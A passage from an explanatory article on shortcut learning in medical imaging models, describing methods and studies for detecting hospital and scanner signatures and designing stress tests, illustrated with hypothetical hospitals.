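| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

How well a probe recognised an attribute poorly predicted how much removing the attribute mattered. The strength of the attribute's link with the finding predicted this much better. Kim and colleagues measured that link by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the finding in people with the attribute divided by the odds in people without it. For pneumonia, the odds are 300 to 700 at Eastgate and 30 to 970 at Westbrook, so the odds ratio between the hospitals is about 14. The size of the odds ratio, on a logarithmic scale, explained 50.6% of the variation in dependence, while the choice of foundation model explained almost none.

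This supports the idea that models use information because it is associated with the diagnosis in the data. But removing heart failure probably also removes real medical evidence, such as an enlarged heart, so a large fall in AUC does not prove that the model used a shortcut. The subtraction is also only linear. A small neural network could still recognise race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91, and a diagnostic network trained end to end might use the remaining information.

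The results are also relevant to a disagreement about fairness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found patient attributes in the features of models for chest, eye and skin images, and argues that encoding them leads to performance gaps between groups. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers' AUCs differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and that removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow the gap. They attribute the gap to differences in how common the findings are in each group.

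Sutariya and Petersen trained detectors on MIMIC-CXR images prepared in several ways and tested them on CheXpert. Blacking out everything but the lungs lowered the AUC for recognising race from the detector's features from 0.623 to 0.566, the largest fall of any method. But the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups barely changed, from 0.078 to 0.079, and diagnosis became worse overall. Cropping the image to a box around the lungs lowered race recognition less, to 0.593, but narrowed the gap to 0.068 and barely affected diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it reduces the encoding of race, but their masking result suggests that this reduction does not by itself narrow the gap.

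### Finding where in the image a shortcut lies

None of these methods shows which part of the image carries the shortcut. Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR, published in December 2025, to find that part without inspecting images one at a time. It compares the diagnostic model under suspicion with a baseline trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data and with a classifier for the suspected attribute, such as sex.

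The program makes a heatmap for each network on every test image, divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by importance. It takes the median rank of each region over all the images. The ranks of the suspect model and the attribute classifier might agree simply because both look at the middle of the chest, so the program first removes what the baseline can explain:

e = R − (a + b × R_baseline)

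where R is a network's list of ranks, and a and b are the numbers that fit it best. It does this for the suspect model and for the attribute classifier, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of leftovers. A high value means that the suspect model departs from the baseline in the same regions that reveal the attribute. Multiplying the leftovers region by region shows where the agreement comes from.

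Achara and colleagues tested it on pleural effusion in CheXpert. They trained the suspect models on 10,000 images in which nearly every patient with effusion was a woman and nearly every patient without it was a man. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. The correlation fell towards zero as they added more men with effusion and women without it. In a similar test with Alzheimer's disease and brain MRI, the correlation was 0.89.

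Probes trained on the models' features could still recognise sex after balancing. For ResNet50, the probe's AUC was 0.924 on the most biased model and 0.909 on the balanced one, although the biased model did far worse on its weakest group of patients. For the other network, the AUC fell more, from 0.877 to 0.758. Probing for sex would therefore have flagged the balanced model, which lacked the shortcut, as well as the biased one.

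The evidence from OSCAR is correlational, since two networks can give weight to the same region for different reasons. The method also depends on the quality of the heatmaps and needs images that line up with one another. Giving less weight to the shortcut regions raised accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75% for one network on photographs of faces, where the cue lay in particular parts of the face. On the radiographs, accuracy in the worst group rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell slightly for the other, perhaps because the signs of sex were spread over the image. The adjustment may therefore help more with a metal side marker, which is confined to one place, than with a manufacturer's texture, which is spread over the image. Researchers also cannot train the balanced baseline on data like the worst COVID-19 datasets.

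### When a model is right to use the hospital

Even if a model does use the hospital, this may make its answers more accurate. Suppose a radiograph shows a faint shadow that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. At Eastgate, where 30% of images show pneumonia, the shadow raises the chance to 68%. At Westbrook, where 3% do, it raises the chance only to 13%. A model that ignored the hospital and used the combined prevalence of 16.5% would estimate 50% at both, which is too low for Eastgate and too high for Westbrook.

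Brown and colleagues point out that some conditions are more common in one sex or at certain ages, so a model that ignores sex and age may perform worse. They therefore count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only when it makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish spurious confounders, such as a marker showing that a patient is in intensive care, from significant ones, such as demographics, and say that researchers need to do more to tell them apart.

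The objection is sound for a model that stays where its developers trained it, but a prevalence that the model reads from the texture is hard to correct. If a suburban hospital with patients like Westbrook's buys Eastgate's make of machine, the model may report a 68% chance for a shadow that deserves 13%. Developers can avoid this by training the model to judge the shadow alone and adding the local prevalence as a separate number:

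log-odds of pneumonia = log(5) + log(local prevalence / (1 − local prevalence))

Each hospital can then enter its own figure and update it when its patients change. This works only if the shadow is equally strong evidence of pneumonia at every hospital, which may not be true if their patients have different kinds of pneumonia.

Knowing a hospital's overall disease prevalence also doesn't help separate its sick patients from its healthy ones. A clue that varies within the hospital, such as the use of a portable machine, can help, but the doctor who requested the bedside X-ray already knows that the patient could not get up.

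Another reply is to train the model where it will be used. Haoran Zhang, a lead author of *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, recommends this for hospitals with enough data, in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Local training makes the prevalence correct at the start, but it won't stay correct if Eastgate later moves its intensive care patients to a new machine. A model that had learned to associate the old machine with severe illness would then give the wrong patients the higher scores.

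## Designing stress tests from acquisition signatures

Before a hospital replaces a machine, it can find out whether a diagnostic model depends on the old one. It needs a stress test, an evaluation that deliberately changes a condition such as the scanner to see whether the model's performance holds. The experiments on chests, hips, brains and tissue slides combine into a procedure with five steps:

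1. Audit the images by training source classifiers on them.
2. Calculate the AUC that a program could reach from the source alone.
3. Break the link between source and diagnosis, then test the model again.
4. Change the suspected cue in the image and keep the patient the same.
5. Repeat the tests on several models that did equally well on the ordinary test.

Suppose two hospitals, Eastgate and Westbrook, build a detector for pleural effusion together. Each contributes 10,000 radiographs for training and 1,000 for testing. Effusion appears in 20% of Eastgate's images and 2% of Westbrook's. The detector reaches an AUC of 0.85 on the combined test set, and a third hospital, Northfield, is considering buying it.

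### Auditing the images

The developers train separate source classifiers for the hospital, scanner model, department, view and year, and test them on new patients. This takes little computing power. Rahbar needed a graphics processor only to extract features from the brain scans and trained every probe on an ordinary processor.

Each audit needs controls. A classifier given only the patients' recorded details, such as age and sex, shows how much of the result could be explained by differences between the patients. Rahbar recommends using an untrained network and a shrunken copy of the raw image as controls, to check whether the trace was already easy to read in the image. Rahbar notes that the papers on two widely used brain models, BrainLM and Brain-JEPA, include no untrained copy and do not report how well a probe can identify the site.

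Suppose the classifier identifies the hospital correctly for 99% of new patients, compared with 61% using age and sex alone. An untrained network does almost as well as the trained one, so switching to a different pretrained network would probably not remove the signature. Another classifier can distinguish bedside machines from fixed ones. The developers find from the records that bedside machines took 120 of Eastgate's 200 test images with effusion, but only 160 of the 800 without effusion.

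An audit can also expose an ordinary mistake, such as the inverted greyscale in Mount Sinai's emergency images, which developers can correct before training anything else.

A low audit score is weaker evidence than a high one, as in the case of the BrainLM features after ComBat. Developers should therefore try more than one kind of classifier before concluding that an acquisition trace is gone.

### The score from the source alone

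Eastgate supplies 200 of the 220 test images with effusion and 800 of the 1,780 without it. The formula for two hospitals gives an AUC of 0.73 for a program that recognises only the hospital. Dividing the images by machine type as well gives four groups.

| Group | Images with effusion | Images without | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastgate, bedside machine | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Eastgate, fixed machine | 80 | 640 | 11% |
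| Westbrook, bedside machine | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Westbrook, fixed machine | 15 | 935 | 2% |

For any number of groups, the developers rank the groups by prevalence and calculate

AUC = Σ p_g × (Q_g + q_g / 2)

where p_g is the share of all diseased images that come from group g, q_g is its share of the healthy images, and Q_g is the share of healthy images in all the groups ranked below it. With two groups this reduces to (1 + p − q) / 2. Here it gives 0.82. The developers should take the ranking from the training images and apply it to the test images, because a ranking of many small groups could otherwise fit the test set by chance.

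The detector's 0.85 is therefore only 0.03 higher than the score of a program that never looks at the lungs. This small gap does not prove that the detector uses the hospital or the machine, since a detector that used only the lungs could also score 0.85. Results within each hospital are more informative. Suppose the AUC is 0.78 at Eastgate and 0.76 at Westbrook. The combined score is higher because half of the pairs compare an Eastgate patient with effusion to a Westbrook patient without it, and the detector must have ranked more than 90% of those correctly. Even Eastgate's 0.78 may partly reflect the type of machine, which alone gives 0.70 there.

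The developers can calculate this from the records before they train a detector. If the source alone would reach an AUC of 0.82, a combined AUC will be hard to interpret.

### Breaking the link with the diagnosis

The developers now build a matched test set, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures. They match each image with effusion to one without it from the same hospital and type of machine. They cannot use two controls per case, because Eastgate's bedside machines supplied 120 images with effusion and only 160 without it. Matching shrinks the test set from 2,000 images to 440.

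Suppose the AUC on the matched set is 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.73 from 220 images of each kind. The detector can find some effusions without cues from the hospital or the machine, but much less well than we would expect from the AUC of 0.85. Part of the drop may come from harder controls, since patients X-rayed in bed often have other lung problems.

Small sample sizes limit this step more than anything else. Westbrook has only 20 test images with effusion, so the interval around its AUC of 0.76 runs from about 0.64 to 0.88. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, had the same problem with PadChest, a much larger collection. They matched images from two makes of machine on pneumonia and age group, which cut the test images for one make from 10,837 to 2,542. When they changed the make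 and the patients' sex together, the smallest matched set had 910 images, 65 of them showing pneumonia.

The developers can also break the link by changing the training data. Following Zech and colleagues, they can train copies of the detector on cohorts in which effusion prevalence is high at Eastgate, equal at both hospitals, or high at Westbrook. If the scores of Westbrook's healthy patients rise as its prevalence in training rises, the detector is using the hospital. Westbrook has only about 200 effusions among its 10,000 training images, so the developers could keep only about 1,800 of those images to reach a prevalence of 11%. The copies would train on less data than the real detector, and all of them should train on the same number of images.

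The developers should also test on hospitals that supplied no training images. With many hospitals, they can put all the images from each one in a single fold, as Howard and colleagues did with tissue slides. With two, they can only train on one and test on the other, or borrow images from Northfield. Even a good result at Northfield would leave some doubt, because the same shortcut may exist inside and outside the training hospitals, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warn in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. For example, the link between bedside machines and severe illness exists in both.

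### An estimate without outside images

Developers often have no images from another hospital. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to estimate a model's AUC at other hospitals from the training hospital's data alone. They tested it on data from 207,487 patients, including X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and written discharge summaries.

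They train the model twice. One copy learns from the normal images. The other learns from images whose pixels the program has put in random order, with a new order each time the image comes up in training. Shuffling destroys every shape and texture and leaves only the mix of brightness values. A doctor could diagnose nothing from such an image, so Ong Ly and colleagues treat anything the shuffled copy learns as a bias from the way the data were collected. They then calculate

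estimated external AUC = internal AUC − AUC of the shuffled copy + 0.5

The formula includes 0.5 because a shuffled copy that learned nothing would score 0.5, and the estimate should then equal the internal AUC. The table gives five of the 11 comparisons. Rounding in the published figures explains small departures from the formula.

| Training images | Outside test images | Internal AUC | Shuffled copy | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
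|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 radiographs | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for diagnosing scarred lungs | CT scans for planning radiotherapy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Across the 11 comparisons, the estimate differed from the actual external AUC by about 0.05 on average, while the internal AUC differed from it by about 0.17. The estimate was closer in eight comparisons and tied in one. The internal AUC was closer in the other two, both for the detector trained on CheXpert. The estimate's largest error was for heart tracings, where it was 0.52 and the actual AUC was 0.70.

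Ong Ly and colleagues also tested the shuffled copies on shuffled external data. The average AUC was 0.52, so almost nothing these copies had learned was useful at another hospital. This is good evidence that the brightness cues were local.

It is harder to explain why the subtraction works. Dack's experiments suggest that much of the signature in a chest radiograph lies in texture, which the shuffled copy cannot learn, so it should miss much of the bias. But it can also learn patient traits such as obesity, which makes an enlarged heart more likely. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions and may partly cancel. There is also no reason to expect the contributions of anatomy and brightness to an AUC to be additive.

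Ong Ly and colleagues say their estimate is not a strict lower bound, and that developers can replace the shuffling with another change that hides the disease, such as blacking out the lungs. The formula is best used as a warning. If a shuffled copy of the effusion detector scored 0.66, the estimate would be 0.69, and the developers would have a strong reason to find images from a third hospital before publishing the 0.85 score.

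### Changing the cue and keeping the patient

A matched test compares different patients, who may differ in unrecorded ways. Editing the image avoids this problem because each patient serves as their own control. However, a model may also fail on an edited image because it looks unlike anything in the training data, so each edit needs a control edit that is equally unusual but leaves the suspected cue unchanged.

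| Suspected cue | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Side marker or printed text | Black it out, or paste in the other hospital's | Black out an equal area without text |
| Borders and framing | Crop to the lungs | Crop by the same amount and keep the suspected border |
| Greyscale processing | Invert it, or apply the other hospital's window | Vary the window within the hospital's usual range |
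| File compression | Save every image at the other hospital's quality | Save it again at its own quality |
| Scanner texture | Image the same person or object on another device | Image it again on the same device |

A window is the range of stored values that the software spreads between black and white. With its centre at L and a width of W, a pixel with stored value x gets the brightness

(x − L + W/2) / W

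and anything below 0 or above 1 becomes pure black or white. Suppose Westbrook uses a centre of 2,000 and a width of 3,000. A pixel of 1,500 then has a brightness of 0.33. If Eastgate's centre is 1,800, the same pixel has a brightness of 0.40. No patient's lungs have changed, so a detector that reads the lungs should give nearly the same score.

The developers now apply Eastgate's settings to Westbrook's 1,000 test images. Suppose the detector flagged 150 of them before and 240 afterwards, while its AUC within Westbrook stayed at 0.76. As with the Adelaide hip detector at Stanford, the AUC does not reflect the shift in scores, but doctors would see 90 more alarms. The developers should therefore report how far each patient's score moved and how many patients crossed the cut-off.

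*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a 2026 study by Thiringer and colleagues, who scanned the same slides on different devices. The models' predicted probabilities shifted from scanner to scanner even where the AUC stayed largely stable.

Imaging the same thing twice is easier with some techniques than with others. A glass slide can be scanned on any number of scanners, and volunteers can travel between MRI machines. A second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, so developers of the effusion detector would do better to process the stored detector readings with each manufacturer's software, or to X-ray a plastic model of a chest on both machines. The model has no effusion, though, so they can use it to detect a shift in the scores but not a loss of accuracy.

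### The same tissue on thirteen devices

PLISM, the dataset that SPECTRA's developers used to make pathology models less sensitive to stains and scanners, is a detailed example of paired images. Ochi, Komura and colleagues made it from tissue of patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital, as described in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* (2024). They put small samples of 46 kinds of tissue side by side in one block of wax, cut 13 slices from it and stained each slice with a different recipe of haematoxylin and eosin.

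They chose the recipes from 64 candidates by measuring how similar the two dyes looked on the slide. From each of six haematoxylin groups, they took the recipes that made the dyes most and least alike, then added their own laboratory's routine recipe. To get extreme colours, they included two recipes that left the tissue in haematoxylin for about 24 hours, which no clinic would do.

Seven slide scanners then photographed every slice, producing 91 whole-slide images. Six smartphones also photographed the slices, all through one microscope with several eyepieces so that they recorded the same spot. Software aligned the pictures and cut them into patches. The larger part of the collection covers 3,417 places in the tissue, each in 91 versions, or 310,947 patches.

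The design separates the effects of device and stain. Images of the same stain from different scanners show exactly the same cells. Ochi and colleagues found that the device influenced hue more than the stain did, while the stain had more influence on brightness and on how strong the colours were. They also mapped the features of a network trained on photographs. Smartphone and scanner images formed separate clusters, but most stains and devices did not form separate clusters within the scanner images.

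Comparing stains is less exact, because a laboratory cannot stain one slice in 13 ways and has to use neighbouring slices from the block, which contain slightly different cells. After alignment, matching points on neighbouring slices were typically 43 micrometres apart, compared with 1 micrometre between a smartphone picture and a scanner picture of the same slice. A patch is about 110 to 130 micrometres wide, so the shift is about a third of its width. If a model's answer changes between two stains, part of the change may come from differences in the tissue.

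PLISM also comes from one hospital, and its small samples were not made to test a diagnosis. It is best suited to measuring how much a network's features or scores change when only the device differs. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) used SCORPION, another set of paired scans, from five scanners. Its method predicts how a scanner has shifted the features of one region of a slide, using other regions of the same slide. This reduced the distance between the features of paired scans by only 16% to 39%.

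### Simulated scanners and stains

Most developers have no paired images and must simulate the change. The simplest simulations alter the brightness, contrast or sharpness of the whole image. *CRS-Bench* (2026) applies blur, compression, lower contrast, noise and a tighter crop to medical images, each at three strengths. It derives the random noise from the image's identifier, so every network receives the same altered image and differences between networks cannot come from random variation in the noise.

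Stammel and colleagues tested whether such changes predict how a model performs on images from a real scanner. They trained pneumonia detectors on PadChest images from one make of machine, Philips or Imaging Dynamics, and tested them on images from the other. They also applied five simple changes to images from the training make and, separately, used a generative network to redraw those images as though the other make had taken them. The network compresses a radiograph into hidden values, then rebuilds it from the same values with a different scanner label, which should keep the patient's anatomy.

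Performance fell substantially on real Philips images, and the simple changes consistently underestimated the fall. Performance rose on real Imaging Dynamics images, which the simple changes failed to predict. The redrawn images predicted the correct direction for every detector. Across 18 detectors, the changes in performance on redrawn and real images had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple change. Developers often use small changes of brightness and sharpness in training to make a model more robust, so a test with the same changes can make the model look more robust than it is.

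Redrawing worked less well on mammograms. It predicted the direction of the change in AUC correctly in 96% of comparisons, but for one scanner, the Senograph 2000D, its average error was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 of the best simple change. The generative network must also be trained on images from the target scanner, though it does not need their diagnoses, so developers could not use it to test a scanner that has just come onto the market.

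Software can change the stain in an image of a tissue slide. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, measured dye colours and strengths in the PLISM dataset. They then separated each test slide into its two dyes, as Macenko's method does, and recombined the dyes using colours and strengths from PLISM. This produced four versions of every slide, one each with weak dyes, strong dyes, dyes of similar colour and dyes of distinct colour.

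These versions are based on real recipes, so a laboratory can compare them with its own slides. But the method leaves out slice thickness, folds, focus, compression and scanner sharpness, so it tests a model only on colour. The test slides came from another collection, and in some of them the dyes were more distinct in colour than in PLISM's most distinct recipe.

### Models that tie on the ordinary test

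Training a network involves chance, for example in the random starting values of some of its filters. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on unseen data from the training setting. These models may have learned different things, but their scores on that data do not reveal the differences.

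Researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, from retinal photographs. The networks differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training, the number that determines the random choices made in that stage. The photographs came from several types of camera, and the researchers left camera type 5 out of the training data.

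The ten networks performed alike on the ordinary test, but their AUCs varied more on the new camera. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues therefore accounted for sample size when they compared the spread of the AUCs on the two sets. The spread was larger on the new camera by 2.47 standard errors, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007).

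Two networks that were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras could also differ considerably in calibration, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual frequency of disease, on the new one. A hospital that bought one of these networks could not have predicted its behaviour on the new camera from the ordinary test.

A stress test on a single model therefore evaluates only that model, not the training procedure that produced it. The developers of the effusion detector should train perhaps ten copies with different seeds and run the matched and edited tests on each. If all ten scored between 0.84 and 0.86 on the combined test but between 0.62 and 0.73 on the matched set, the developers would have good reason to prefer the copy that scored 0.73. They should then test that copy on new matched images, because the best of ten scores is partly due to luck.

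Schoenpflug and colleagues applied the same idea to 306 models that detect microsatellite instability in bowel cancer. They trained 300 of these, varying the foundation model, the seed, the data split and the hospitals included. They tested each model on slides from 738 patients and recorded its AUC on the original stain and the range of its AUC across the original and simulated stains.

The AUCs ran from 0.769 to 0.911 and the ranges from 0.007 to 0.079. Models with higher AUCs tended to have slightly smaller ranges, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). The ten models that were both accurate and steady had nearly identical AUCs, from 0.902 to 0.911, but their ranges differed more. Those built on UNI2-h had ranges of 0.009 to 0.013, and those built on H-optimus-1 had ranges of 0.020 to 0.024.

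Models built on Virchow2 were less stable when the stain changed than those built on UNI2-h, although Virchow2 had the higher robustness index in both comparisons of neighbouring patches. The index describes a foundation model's features, while this test measured the finished diagnostic models and varied only the stain. Developers should run stress tests on the model that doctors will use.

### What a repair has to show

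If the effusion detector fails, its developers may retrain it to ignore the hospital, and they then need evidence that the fix worked. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, by Müller and Berens, compares several fixes using the same set of tests.

Müller and Berens trained networks to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert images selected so that the patient's sex correctly predicted the diagnosis in 95% of them. One way to try to reduce a network's reliance on sex is rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often. Another is to train against an adversary, as Janizek's team did for the view. A third is to split the network's features into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalize statistical dependence between them. This dependence can be measured with distance correlation or mutual information,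 both of which are zero only when the parts are independent.

They tested every network on the collection's ordinary test images, on a balanced set in which sex and effusion were unrelated, and on an inverted set in which the link between them was reversed. They also measured how often a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the features meant for the disease. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

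| Training | AUC, ordinary | AUC, balanced | AUC, inverted | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

The standard network's shortcut hardly shows in the first two columns. Its AUC was the same on the ordinary and balanced sets, probably because sex and effusion were almost unrelated in the ordinary set. On the inverted set, it did worse than guessing. A repaired network should therefore keep its performance when the link between sex and effusion is reversed, and developers must also check that it has not lost accuracy elsewhere.

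A method can do well on a stress test without making the source unreadable. Simple rebalancing did almost as well as the best methods on the inverted set, even though the patient's sex could still be predicted from its features 67% of the time. Training took two minutes with rebalancing, three with distance correlation and rebalancing, and 52 with the mutual information penalty.

In a second medical test, Müller and Berens imitated acquisition noise by filtering a narrow band of fine detail out of retinal scans. The standard network's AUC fell from 0.99 on unfiltered scans to 0.74 on the inverted set, while distance correlation with rebalancing kept it at 0.98. Neither medical test used actual scanners, and a real manufacturer's processing would be harder to remove than one artificial filter.

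The link between cue and diagnosis was also unusually strong, with a Cramér's V of 0.9, whereas the V between hospital and effusion is 0.29 in Eastgate and Westbrook's test images. The repairs gave limited benefit when the link was moderate, so the developers should not expect a gain as large as the one in the table.

A fall in performance after a repair can be hard to interpret. On one set of TCGA images, the performance of SPECTRA's seven tuned pathology models fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points in those 20. The models may have stopped using signs of the hospital, which help on TCGA, or lost information about the tissue. On another American collection, CPTAC, the average AUC over 38 tasks rose for all seven models, which favours the first explanation but does not settle it. Repeating the TCGA tests with each hospital's images confined to one fold would give clearer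 evidence.

### Cues that nobody suspected

These tests cover only the cues that someone thought to test. The developers matched on hospital and type of machine, but the effusion detector could also rely on the drainage tubes that doctors insert to remove the fluid, or on a technologist's habit of framing sick patients loosely. Matching on more variables would shrink the test set further.

Some methods look for shortcuts without being told in advance what they might be. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, find the layers of a network in which a shortcut's features appear, partly by measuring how early in the network the prediction for each image settles. They found that a shortcut's visual complexity, its depth in the network and the model's reliance on it were correlated. However, locating a shortcut's features in a layer does not show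 that they cause the model's predictions, as Pedersen and colleagues found with their pneumothorax probes.

An implausible target, like the beans in the knee study, can serve as a broader check for confounders that nobody can name.

A model that loses one cue may also start using another, as the knee researchers found. Suppose the developers crop out the side markers and retrain the effusion detector, and its AUC on the combined test set falls only from 0.85 to 0.84. The markers may never have mattered, or the new detector may now recognise the hospital from image texture. Editing the markers in images given to the original detector would distinguish these cases, so the developers should run the edits before retraining. They then have to repeat the whole procedure on the new model.

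### Reporting results by scanner and site

Regulators have addressed the acquisition site mainly in relation to how developers divide their data. Ong Ly and colleagues describe guiding principles for machine learning published by the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator. Under the fourth principle, training and test sets should not overlap, and developers should consider data acquisition and site factors. Ong Ly and colleagues describe this as guidance and note that there were no universally accepted laws on the matter in 2024. As they describe it, the principle supports holding out whole hospitals but does not call for separate results for each scanner.

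*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), the preprint of the retinal study, mentions that some medical reporting standards require tests on data that differ from the training data. Müller and Berens list the EU's AI Act, World Health Organization guidance and American oversight of medical devices among the frameworks that emphasize robustness. That is a much more general demand than a table of results by scanner.

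Such a table would be easy to produce, but some rows might include too few diseased patients to be useful. For the effusion detector, it would have four rows, one for each combination of hospital and machine. Westbrook's bedside machines contributed only five images with effusion. If the AUC in that row were 0.70, its confidence interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.97, so the detector could be useless or excellent. A rule that required results for every scanner would also have to set a minimum number of diseased patients for each.
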